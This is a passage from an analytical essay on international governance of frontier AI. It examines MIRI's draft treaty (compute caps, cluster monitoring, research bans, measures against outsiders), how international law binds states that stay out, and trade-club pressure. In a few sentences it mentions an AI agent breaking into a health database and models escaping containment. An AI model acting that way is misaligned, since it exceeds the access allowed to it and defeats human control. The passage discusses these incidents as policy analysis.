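| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Frontier models already exceeded it when the draft appeared. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, had used about three times as much compute, and Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, but developers could not spend more than 10²³ FLOP on training them further.

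Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. They set their numerical limits low because a limit that is too high could be fatal, while one that is too low only sacrifices the benefits of better models. That reasoning is similar to the strong form of the precautionary principle, and Sunstein's objection applies to it. If better models would save many lives through new medicines, a low limit could be deadly too. The exception for medical AI partly addresses this objection.

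Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, and place it in a declared site open to monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A small hidden cluster could therefore train a model that should have been monitored, but would be impractical for training a banned one. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and could still run existing models on them.

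The draft's most unusual provisions are its limits on research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train in one year would take about 1.2 × 10²² four years later, barely enough to require monitoring. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, as well as work on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications could continue. Officials would interview specialists and track where they work, which Scher and colleagues think is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

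Restricting research makes sense if the compute limits have to last for decades, but it would be hard to define which research to restrict. A method for training a better medical model may also train a better general one. The draft leaves such cases to a technical body, which would decide what scientists around the world may study, teach and publish.

### Measures against states that stay out

Under the proposal in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against outsiders, though they would not have to enforce the ban on them. These measures start with trade: parties could easily buy AI chips from one another, but sales to outsiders would be refused by default. Outsiders could still rent computing power in member countries under monitoring, though the coalition could withdraw that access too.

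If a state that had not joined pursued superintelligence anyway, parties could restrict its trade, freeze assets, ban visas or appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its systems, seize its chips or attack its data centres. A party that did so would have to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, limit the action to what was necessary, and not use it to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

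Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks show that states do act in this way, but not that it is lawful or that it works for long. A state outside the treaty would have made no promise not to retaliate. Such threats are also most credible against countries that cannot hit back, but the countries most likely to build superintelligence are the two nuclear powers that would lead the coalition.

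Leaving would be difficult as well. A party would have to give a year's notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they could find. A country that left could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

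### The costs MIRI admits

Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to their plan. The world would give up useful AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would surrender its lead, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", accept that governments could abuse the new powers, and say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They think these drawbacks are still better than even a 10% chance of human extinction.

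Scher and colleagues also warn that the plan could stop working. It controls how developers train new models but mostly leaves the use of existing ones alone, which is safe only while existing models cannot do much to advance AI research. If they can, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use models, and Scher and colleagues do not know how hard that would be. In August 2025, they judged that existing systems were not obviously capable enough to cause this problem. The Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026 suggests that this has changed, so such a treaty would probably now need stricter controls than they proposed.

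### Slowness

Eco-Business' *Can the world build institutions fast enough to govern AI?* makes the common complaint that AI is advancing faster than the international rules meant to manage it. A law journal article, *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), addresses the more basic question of whether international law should be used to govern AI at all.

Supporters argue persuasively that a treaty can stay up to date if negotiators put the principles in the text and let experts revise the numbers. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Under Miotti's 2023 proposed treaty, members would have to review the threshold at least once a year.

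Getting states to agree to a treaty is a bigger problem. They agreed to the Chernobyl convention quickly because it required little of them and followed a disaster. MIRI proposes starting with small steps, and Scher and colleagues sketch a path on which the United States and China would first agree not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would next exchange confidential reports on powerful systems and give notice of large training runs, then test inspection methods, and only after that accept limits. Arms control often developed this way, but over decades, and Scher and colleagues say that delay makes the plan less likely to work. The best reason to start with the early steps is that they would be worth taking even if the later ones never came.

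### Control by the great powers

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China far more power than anyone else. They would be the only initial members of the Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Amendments would take effect once the Council agreed, so countries such as Brazil or India could be bound by limits they had never accepted. They could leave only by giving up their large chip clusters. This arrangement resembles the kind of "small circle" that China's ambassador attacked at the Security Council, although it would include China.

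Scher and colleagues reply that the arrangement reflects who already holds power over AI, and that a small council can react faster. Other countries could negotiate for seats, and they would gain access to chips and AI services and protection from a danger they cannot prevent alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is similarly unequal, since it lets five states keep nuclear weapons, yet nearly every country joined it.

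But MIRI's draft has a flaw that this reply does not address. Surprise inspections of suspected sites would need the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. MIRI's draft instead relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other. That might reassure the two governments, but other countries would have to trust what they reported.

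### Concentrated authority

A body that tracks chips, approves training and supervises researchers could help a government control its own people. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give societies time to decide who should have that power. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and openness as safeguards.

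The reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. Someone who expects capable AI to spread among many companies and countries would see the treaty as creating a concentration of power that might not otherwise arise. The milder proposals largely avoid this dispute, because a duty to report incidents gives an international body information but little control.

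### Governments that refuse

Another objection to a ban is that some countries would refuse to join. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, responds in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* It argues that leaders who understood the threat would want to join a ban and help enforce it out of fear for their own lives. It notes that even North Korea has never used the nuclear weapons it built in defiance of international law.

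North Korea is a poor example here because it understood the dangers of nuclear war and built the weapons anyway, since having them seemed safer than not having them. A government could make the same judgement about very powerful AI if it believed that its own scientists could control the result. The answer works only for leaders who think that superintelligence would kill its builders too, and governments are far from agreeing on that. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement, and described the races between companies and between the two superpowers as barely controlled.

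## What international law can require of a state that has not joined

International law protects a state's right to stay out of an AI treaty. Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty does not create "either obligations or rights for a third State without its consent", so American officials are correct that a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses it. But states also have duties under the UN Charter and under customary international law, which binds states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. Some of these duties apply even to a state that has signed no agreement on AI.

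The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in 1970 but never ratified it. Its right to disregard treaties it has not joined therefore comes from customary international law.

Suppose 90 countries agree to ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. State S refuses to join, and a company then trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in a data centre on S's territory. S is not in breach of the agreement, but it may have broken another rule of international law.

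### Written consent

A state can accept a single duty from a treaty without joining it. Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties must intend the provision to create that duty, and the outside state must expressly accept it in writing.

The leading case concerns Switzerland, which was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles of 1919. France argued that the treaty had abolished some old customs-free zones on the French side of the border near Geneva. Switzerland had accepted part of the relevant article in a diplomatic note but had objected to the part about the zones. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice, then the world court, held that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and France had to move its customs posts back.

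S could therefore reject the cap and still agree in writing to report accidents. Article 36 also lets a treaty offer rights to outsiders, and an outsider that uses such a right must meet its conditions. Under MIRI's draft, for example, outsiders that rented computing power in member countries would have to accept monitoring.

A state's consent to a treaty does not count if it was given because of an unlawful threat or use of force. At the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention, many developing countries wanted the same rule for economic pressure, but Western governments objected, and the conference instead condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. So the treaty would bind S if it joined to regain access to AI chips, but probably not if it joined because the parties had threatened to bomb its data centres. This could be a problem for MIRI's draft, which allows attacks on outsiders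 as a last resort.

### When a treaty rule becomes custom

A treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes custom, as Article 38 acknowledges. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) explained the conditions in 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to fix their boundaries with West Germany by equidistance, which means drawing a line that is always equally far from the two coasts. Germany's coast curves inward, so this method would have given it an unusually small share. The equidistance rule came from a 1958 convention that 39 states had joined by the start of 1969, according to Casebriefs' *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. West Germany had not joined, but its neighbours argued that the rule had become custom.

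The judges rejected this by 11 votes to 6. They first asked whether the rule could serve as a general rule of law. *North Sea Continental Shelf cases* quotes the judgment's term for this, a "fundamentally norm-creating character". The judges doubted that the rule qualified, because the convention told states to try to reach agreement first, made an exception for undefined "special circumstances" and let states opt out of the article. They also wanted very wide participation in the treaty, including by the states with most at stake. Finally, states had to follow the rule almost uniformly, because they believed the law required it.

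That last condition is hard to meet. The court heard of about fifteen boundaries that states had drawn by equidistance, but more than half of the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon joined it, so they might have been applying it. The other states might have chosen the method because it was convenient. The American scholar Richard Baxter later pointed out that the more states join a treaty, the fewer outsiders remain whose behaviour could show that its rules have become custom.

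A compute cap would do badly on the test for customary international law. A number that experts revise every year is hard to treat as a general rule of law. The United States and China also have the most at stake, so a custom could hardly form while either rejected it. If both joined, the cap might one day bind a smaller state that had not joined, but only if other non-members also kept to it out of a sense of legal duty.

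A simple duty to warn other countries of a dangerous AI accident would have a better chance of becoming custom. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* recommends narrow agreements on separate problems, such as autonomous weapons, mainly because states could reach them more easily. Narrow rules would probably also become custom more easily.

Customary international law can bind a powerful state. In 1986 the ICJ could not apply the UN Charter to American support for rebels in Nicaragua, because the United States had excluded disputes under multilateral treaties from the court's jurisdiction. The judges instead applied the customary bans on force and intervention and found the United States had broken them. The American government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply.

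### Persistent objectors

Even if the cap became customary law, S might be exempt as a persistent objector. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* describes this exception to the rule that custom binds all states. The commission, a UN body of legal experts, requires a state to object while the rule is still forming, make its objection clear to other states and keep objecting.

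The usual authority for the persistent objector doctrine is a 1951 case about Norway's fishing waters. Britain argued that a state could not draw a line longer than ten miles across the mouth of a bay and claim the water behind it. The ICJ said that this rule would not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it. But the court had already found that no general ten-mile rule existed, so its statement about Norway's opposition did not decide the case. According to a University of Liverpool commentary, no court has ever applied the doctrine, and only a handful of states have relied on it in real disputes.

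The White House has made statements that could support an objection, such as Kratsios' total rejection of global AI governance, but a statement that broad may not count as an objection to a specific rule. An objecting state must also avoid contradicting itself, although Yeini notes in *The Persistent Objector Doctrine* that nobody has clearly defined what counts as a contradiction. A government that rejected a duty to report AI incidents while demanding reports from China might lose its exemption.

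### Peremptory norms and Antarctica

A few rules of international law, called peremptory norms, allow no exceptions, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. In 2022 the International Law Commission adopted conclusions on these norms that list examples, including the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. The list is not exhaustive, but nothing on it limits how anyone may train an AI model. S would violate a peremptory norm by using the model to commit genocide, but not by allowing the training run.

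Governments have disagreed about whether persistent objection matters for peremptory norms. In a United Nations debate, Britain's delegate said persistent objections help show whether states have accepted a rule as peremptory. The delegate from Cyprus thought the objector's exemption should not apply to peremptory norms. Both could be right, because objections might stop a norm from becoming peremptory but not exempt any state once it has become so.

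Even a peremptory norm does not guarantee a hearing in court. In 2006 the ICJ ruled that it could not hear the Democratic Republic of the Congo's claim that Rwanda had committed genocide, because Rwanda had not consented to its jurisdiction.

Some lawyers think a treaty can also create a regime for a particular territory that every state must respect. Their usual example is the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. Its parties promise to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that nobody acts against the treaty.

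An older precedent concerns the Åland Islands in the Baltic, which Russia promised Britain and France in 1856 not to fortify. In 1920 a League of Nations committee of jurists concluded that newly independent Finland had to keep Russia's promise, and that Sweden could insist on it although Sweden had never been a party. But the International Law Commission could not agree on a general rule of this kind and left it out of the draft that became the Vienna Convention. Malaysia, which had attacked the Antarctic Treaty for years as an exclusive club, joined it in 2011.

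The comparison with Antarctica gives little support for binding S. All seven countries with territorial claims there were founding parties to the treaty, so they were partly making rules for land they regarded as their own. No group of countries has such a claim to a data centre in S.

### Orders from the Security Council

UN members have already agreed, in Article 25 of the Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it can impose economic measures or authorise force under Chapter VII. Its orders override conflicting duties under other treaties. In 1992 Libya asked the ICJ to protect it from pressure to hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, arguing that an aviation treaty let it try them at home. The court refused to step in while the case was pending, because Libya's duty to obey the Council appeared to come first.

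The Council usually deals with a particular crisis, but it has twice come close to passing general legislation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Resolution 1373 required every state to make financing terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. Many of these duties came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force. In 2004 Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws prohibiting private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It applied to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it did not require them to give up their own weapons.

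A similar resolution could require every state to license large training runs, and S would then have to obey. But nine of the Council's fifteen members would have to vote for it, and none of the five permanent members could vote against it. The United States and Russia both told the Council in September that controls on AI were a national matter. Because a permanent member can veto even a Chapter VII measure aimed at itself, the Council could impose rules on a small country if the permanent members agreed, but not on the United States or China.

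### Harm from a state's own territory

Every state already has some duty to stop people from using its territory to harm other countries. In the classic case, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered limits on the fumes. It said that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, when there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

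The ICJ stated the duty more generally in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in the Corfu Channel and killed dozens of sailors. The court held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. It said that a state is obliged "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" against the rights of others.

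These cases led to a duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make a proper effort to prevent serious harm but does not require it to succeed. An accident does not by itself show that a state broke the law, and a state that made no serious attempt to control an obvious danger might have broken it even if no accident occurred.

### The 2025 climate opinion

The ICJ's most important recent account of due diligence is its 23 July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but governments and courts treat them as strong evidence of what the law is. In this one, the judges directly considered states that have not joined the climate treaties.

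They held that customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined those treaties. A state that complies fully and in good faith with the treaties has probably met most of its customary duties. An outsider that co-operates to an equivalent degree may also meet them, but one that does not has the "full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with customary law. The treaties therefore provide a standard for judging an outsider's conduct, even though they do not bind it.

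The judges added that states do not have to conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts to find some form of collective action. Just attending talks may not be enough, since the court had already said in the North Sea case that negotiations must be more than a formality.

The opinion matters most for countries that leave a treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) connected it to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Foster, in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, explains that customary international law continues to bind the United States after that withdrawal, which took effect in January 2026.

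Much of the opinion would apply well to frontier AI. According to the judges, a state must regulate private companies as well as its own agencies. It must take more care when harm is more likely or more severe, much as the earlier inequality for a safety review multiplied q by L. Richer and more capable states must do more. A state may also have to assess a risky project before it begins, and to notify and consult countries that the project could affect.

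### How far the reasoning extends to AI

Lawyers disagree about how much of this applies to AI. Just Security's *AI Governance in the Age of Uncertainty* argues that international law is technology-neutral, so existing rules already cover AI, and due diligence can help define what states should do about it. It is cautious about a new treaty, partly because negotiators might weaken those rules to reach consensus.

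In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. They say that this principle and the human right to life together already oblige states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though nobody knows how large that risk is.

The climate opinion partly supports them. The ICJ treated precaution as an integral part of due diligence, and agreed that a state fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But the judges were discussing the environment and used precaution to decide how much care a state owes. They did not announce a general duty to regulate every possible catastrophe. The right to life is also an uneven legal basis, because China has never ratified the main human rights treaty that protects it, and the United States denies that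 its duties under that treaty extend beyond American territory.

Governments disagree about whether the duty to prevent harm fully applies in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands have said that a state must take reasonable steps against cyberattacks from its territory, but Britain said in 2021 that there was not yet enough state practice to establish a specific customary rule of due diligence in cyberspace.

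Evidence is a further problem. The ICJ said that states owe more care when there is generally recognised evidence that serious harm is highly probable, and it could rely on decades of climate science. No such agreement exists about human extinction from AI, though there is far better evidence that AI agents can break into other people's computers. The United States probably did not breach its duty merely because an OpenAI agent got into an Australian health database, but after the incidents of 2026 American officials would struggle to argue that they had no warning.

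By the same reasoning, it is fairly clear that S must take care not to harm other countries but does not have to comply with the cap. If its regulators made the company test the model, checked that the model could not escape and warned other countries of the risks, S probably met its duty even though the run was ten times over the cap. If they ignored reports that the company's earlier models had escaped, S would be in serious legal difficulty.

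The treaty could still raise the standard of care. The ICJ said that current standards, including non-binding ones, help define due diligence. If 90 countries required containment tests, S would find it harder to justify skipping them. Even a G20 declaration might have some effect. But the judges had a strong reason to treat the climate treaties as a benchmark because nearly every country had joined them. An AI treaty without the United States and China would be a weaker benchmark.

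Other countries might also struggle to find a court with jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case, and China does not accept it either. The UN General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change, and no state could veto the request. That may be the most realistic way to settle what obligations states outside a treaty already have.

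### Lawful pressure and the limits on force

The parties do not need to prove a breach before they treat S less generously. A state may withdraw benefits it never owed, such as aid or visas, a practice lawyers call retorsion. In the Nicaragua case, the ICJ held that customary international law does not oblige a country to keep trading with another, but that the American trade embargo broke a friendship treaty with Nicaragua. Before cutting off S's supply of chips, the parties would therefore have to check what they had promised S under trade agreements, which often contain exceptions for national security.

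Countermeasures are a stronger response. They are acts that would normally be illegal, such as refusing to carry out a treaty, but are lawful in response to another state's breach. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in 2001. The injured state must normally first call on the other to comply and offer to negotiate. Its measures must aim to end the breach rather than punish it, must be proportionate, and must stop once the other state complies.

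The ICJ has enforced the rule that a response must be proportionate. Hungary agreed to build dams on the Danube with Czechoslovakia but later abandoned the project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river on its own territory. In 1997 the court found that Hungary had broken the agreement, but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

Refusing to join a treaty is not a breach, so the parties could not use countermeasures to force S to sign. To use countermeasures at all, they would have to show that S had broken some other duty, probably due diligence. An injured country would have the best claim. In the climate opinion, the ICJ allowed any state to complain about a breach of the customary duty to protect the climate, because all states share an interest in the atmosphere. A model that nobody could control would be a closer parallel to climate change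 than a break-in at one country's hospitals, which is mainly a wrong to that country. Even then, lawyers disagree about whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures as well as complain.

States can almost never lawfully use force against a state that has not joined. The UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority. Some governments think self-defence also covers an attack that is about to happen, but a training run that might produce a dangerous model months later would not meet that test. In 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel said was needed to prevent a future nuclear attack.

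A treaty cannot remove this protection from a state outside it. The parties to MIRI's proposed treaty could promise not to retaliate against one another for attacking S's data centres, but they could not give up S's rights on its behalf. A clause that authorised aggression would also be void because it would conflict with a peremptory norm. A breach by S would not permit its neighbours to enter its territory and fix the problem either. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and the ICJ ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty.

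### Reaching the company instead

Other governments may be able to regulate the company even when they cannot compel S. A state can regulate its own nationals abroad, as the United States has done since 1977 by punishing American companies that bribe foreign officials. If the company is based in a member country, that country could forbid it to exceed the cap anywhere in the world.

The company could try to avoid this by giving the work to a subsidiary registered in S. In 1970 the ICJ treated a company as Canadian because it had its registration and head office in Canada, although Belgians owned most of its shares. By the same reasoning, the subsidiary would have the nationality of S. The parent's government could order the parent to control the subsidiary, but S might resist. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment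 for a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch court ordered one subsidiary to deliver its goods, ruling that the American rules did not bind it because it was a Dutch company. The administration lifted the ban a few months later.

Suppliers are often easier to control, because a government can forbid companies on its territory to sell S advanced chips. *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (Llerena, 2023) cites an estimate that building the same AI system with older or general-purpose chips can cost tens to thousands of times more. But such bans work only if the governments with jurisdiction over the suppliers take part. The main manufacturer is in Taiwan, which might be unable to join the treaty because most countries do not recognise it as a state, though it could still pass matching laws. If S were the United States, many of the leading chip designers would be in S itself.

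Member countries can also set conditions for selling to their citizens, as the EU does in its AI Act. European courts have long accepted similar rules. In 1988 the European Court of Justice held that the European Commission could penalise foreign wood pulp producers for fixing the prices they charged European customers. A regulator could fine the company in S or ban its model from the market, but it could not send inspectors to S without S's permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice confirmed in 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless a rule allows it.

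Control over customers is no use if the company trains the model only for itself or for S's army. It also does little about an open-weight model, because people in member countries could download it without buying anything from S.

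## How agreements put pressure on states outside them

The parties to an AI treaty could lawfully stop selling chips to a state that stayed out, unless they had promised it that trade. This might change what the state does. Groups of countries have put similar pressure on outsiders over refrigerants, banking, aviation, shipping and nuclear reactors, and the outsiders have often given way.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

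The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies then used in refrigerators, aerosols and electronics factories. A country that stayed out could have benefited from the repaired ozone layer while taking over the CFC business. Article 4 made that harder by requiring parties to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them by 1993. Parties later banned imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

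The threat of a trade ban may have helped persuade South Korea to join the Montreal Protocol in 1992, even though the treaty's parties could not have carried it out. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), Korean factories met 36% of the country's demand for ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so Korea could probably have become self-sufficient. But it also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty required its parties to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if no CFCs remained in them. This threatened Korea's sales to the United States and Europe. The parties dropped the idea of banning such goods a year after Korea joined, because their experts had found that tracing the chemicals would cost far more than it was worth.

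Trade pressure was not enough without financial aid. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, although the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. India and China made clear they would join only if they received enough aid. In 1990 the parties agreed on a fund, with $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. Membership then rose quickly, and each new party reduced the market left to outsiders. By 1997 only 24 countries, with about 120 million people in total, remained outside.

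Rooper (2024) notes in *An International Climate Success Story* that the treaty began with only 46 ratifications, but these included all the major producers. Every country had joined by 2009, and ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen by 98% since 1990. Cheap substitutes, which appeared sooner than industry had predicted, explain much of this success.

A country could also escape the trade ban without joining. Under paragraph 8 of UNEP's *Article 4*, the parties may trade with an outsider if they find it "in full compliance" with the controls and it has submitted data to show this. The ban therefore pressed outsiders to follow the controls but left them free not to sign. According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about whether its main purpose was to increase membership or to stop factories from moving to countries outside the treaty. The OECD found very few examples of such moves.

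### Banks, airlines, ships and reactors

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, works without a treaty. It issues recommendations and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then examine payments from those countries more closely or refuse them. In 2000 FATF listed the Philippines, which was not a member. The Philippines passed its first law against money laundering in September 2001, just before FATF's deadline for tougher measures, and came off the list in 2005.

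*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites FATF figures showing that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The paper cautions that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. Listing also has little effect on countries with few financial ties left to lose, such as Iran and North Korea, which have been on FATF's blacklist for years.

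The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If a regulator fails, airlines from that country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. The FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023, after Mexico reformed its aviation law. Mexico already belonged to the aviation treaty, so this is better evidence that a country with a large market can enforce a standard than that it can get an outsider to accept one.

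Shipping is a closer parallel to the problem of outsiders, because an owner can register a ship in almost any country. The main treaty on pollution from ships requires its parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than their own. Inspectors can detain a substandard ship in port until its owner fixes it, whatever flag it flies. Owners who need those ports therefore gain little from registering in a country that has rejected the treaty. A single country with a large market can even set a standard that others follow. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a 1990 US law phased in double hulls for tankers using the country's ports, and an international rule followed two years later.

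Nuclear exports are the most discouraging precedent. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 they agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to the five recognised nuclear powers and to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear sites. India refused, ran short of reactor fuel and kept its weapons. In 2008 the group exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted a strategic partner and a market for reactors. India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but not its military sites.

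The suppliers got something in return for the exemption, but they waived their main condition for the country whose test had led them to form the group. The holdout got its exemption because it was too valuable to exclude.

### When an outsider decides to join

These cases fit a simple economic model. No world government can enforce a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing: each member must prefer to stay in. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) modelled such treaties and found that they could do little good when many countries shared the problem, because each country did better by letting the others bear the cost. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) showed that, depending on the problem, full cooperation may be impossible among as few as three countries or possible among as many as 200. Frontier AI at least starts with few developers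 and few home governments.

A penalty for staying out changes the decision. Suppose an outsider gains 40 by ignoring the rules and values access to the whole market at 100. If the members control a share *s* of that market and shut it out, the outsider loses 100 × *s*. It therefore joins when

100 × *s* > 40

or when the members control more than 40% of the market.

| Members' share of the market | Outsider's loss from exclusion | Outsider's gain from ignoring the rules | Decision |
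|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35 | 40 | Stays out |
| 45% | 45 | 40 | Joins |

A club with 35% of the market attracts no new members. If a country with another 10% joins anyway, the share rises to 45%, and every other outsider in the same position now wants to join. That country would lose 5 by joining first, so the members could persuade it with a payment of slightly more than 5. The ozone fund did something similar for India and China. Conversely, if a member with 10% leaves a club with 45%, the others have a reason to leave as well.

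The threat of exclusion also works only if members would gain more than they lose by carrying it out. Suppose that shutting out one country would lose them 15 in trade and gain them only 10 from protecting their own firms against unregulated competitors and warning other countries. They would do better to keep trading, and an outsider that knows this can ignore the threat. Members of the Montreal Protocol could do without CFCs from outsiders because they had other suppliers and, before long, substitutes. The nuclear suppliers eventually decided that they were losing too much by excluding India.

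In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) applied this reasoning to climate change. Members of his proposed club would set a minimum price on carbon emissions and charge a flat tariff on all imports from non-members. In one example, every rich country except the United States has joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton. The United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but a 4% tariff makes it $44.1 billion better off inside.

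Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion that the United States would gain by imposing tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Without that gain, joining would still leave it about $7.4 billion better off. The model assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus would amend trade law to forbid retaliation.

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, had no such penalty. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. When Nordhaus ran his model with the original Kyoto group and no tariff, the coalition collapsed every time.

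Strict rules are harder to spread through trade pressure. At a carbon price of $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring every region into Nordhaus's club, because obeying the rule cost far more while the penalty stayed the same. In the simpler example, a stricter rule might raise the gain from ignoring it from 40 to 90, and the members would then need more than 90% of the market. A country might agree to report AI accidents under trade pressure, but it is much less likely to accept the near-halt to AI development in MIRI's draft treaty.

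Later models disagree about whether a climate club could bring in every country. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimated that it would, and that it would achieve 33% to 68% of the ideal cut in emissions, depending on whether the founders are the EU alone, the EU and the United States, or those two and China. Taxing only the carbon in imported goods would achieve 3.4%. In a model by Bourany (2024), the best club charges outsiders a 50% tariff, and four large fossil fuel producers, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, still stay out. An AI agreement will likewise lack the countries it most needs if those with the most to lose are the last to join.

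### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a similar club for civilian AI. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, much as the FAA rates foreign aviation regulators. To qualify, a country might have to license the training of models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would inspect the companies, so the United States would not have to show OpenAI's methods to foreign officials. The organisation could inspect companies for small countries that lacked the staff.

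Certified countries would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Governments often hesitate to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather let the others do it. Here the bans would already be in national law, so a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to repeal its own ban and risk losing its certification. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a country with a key market left, others might follow, and the agreement might not survive.

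The import ban would be difficult to enforce. A car designed with an uncertified model looks like any other car, just as a circuit board cleaned with CFCs looked like any other board. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on selling access to the model itself would be more practical, though neither ban would work against open-weight models. A large company offering an AI service cannot easily hide which country it operates from.

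### Chips, machines and cloud services

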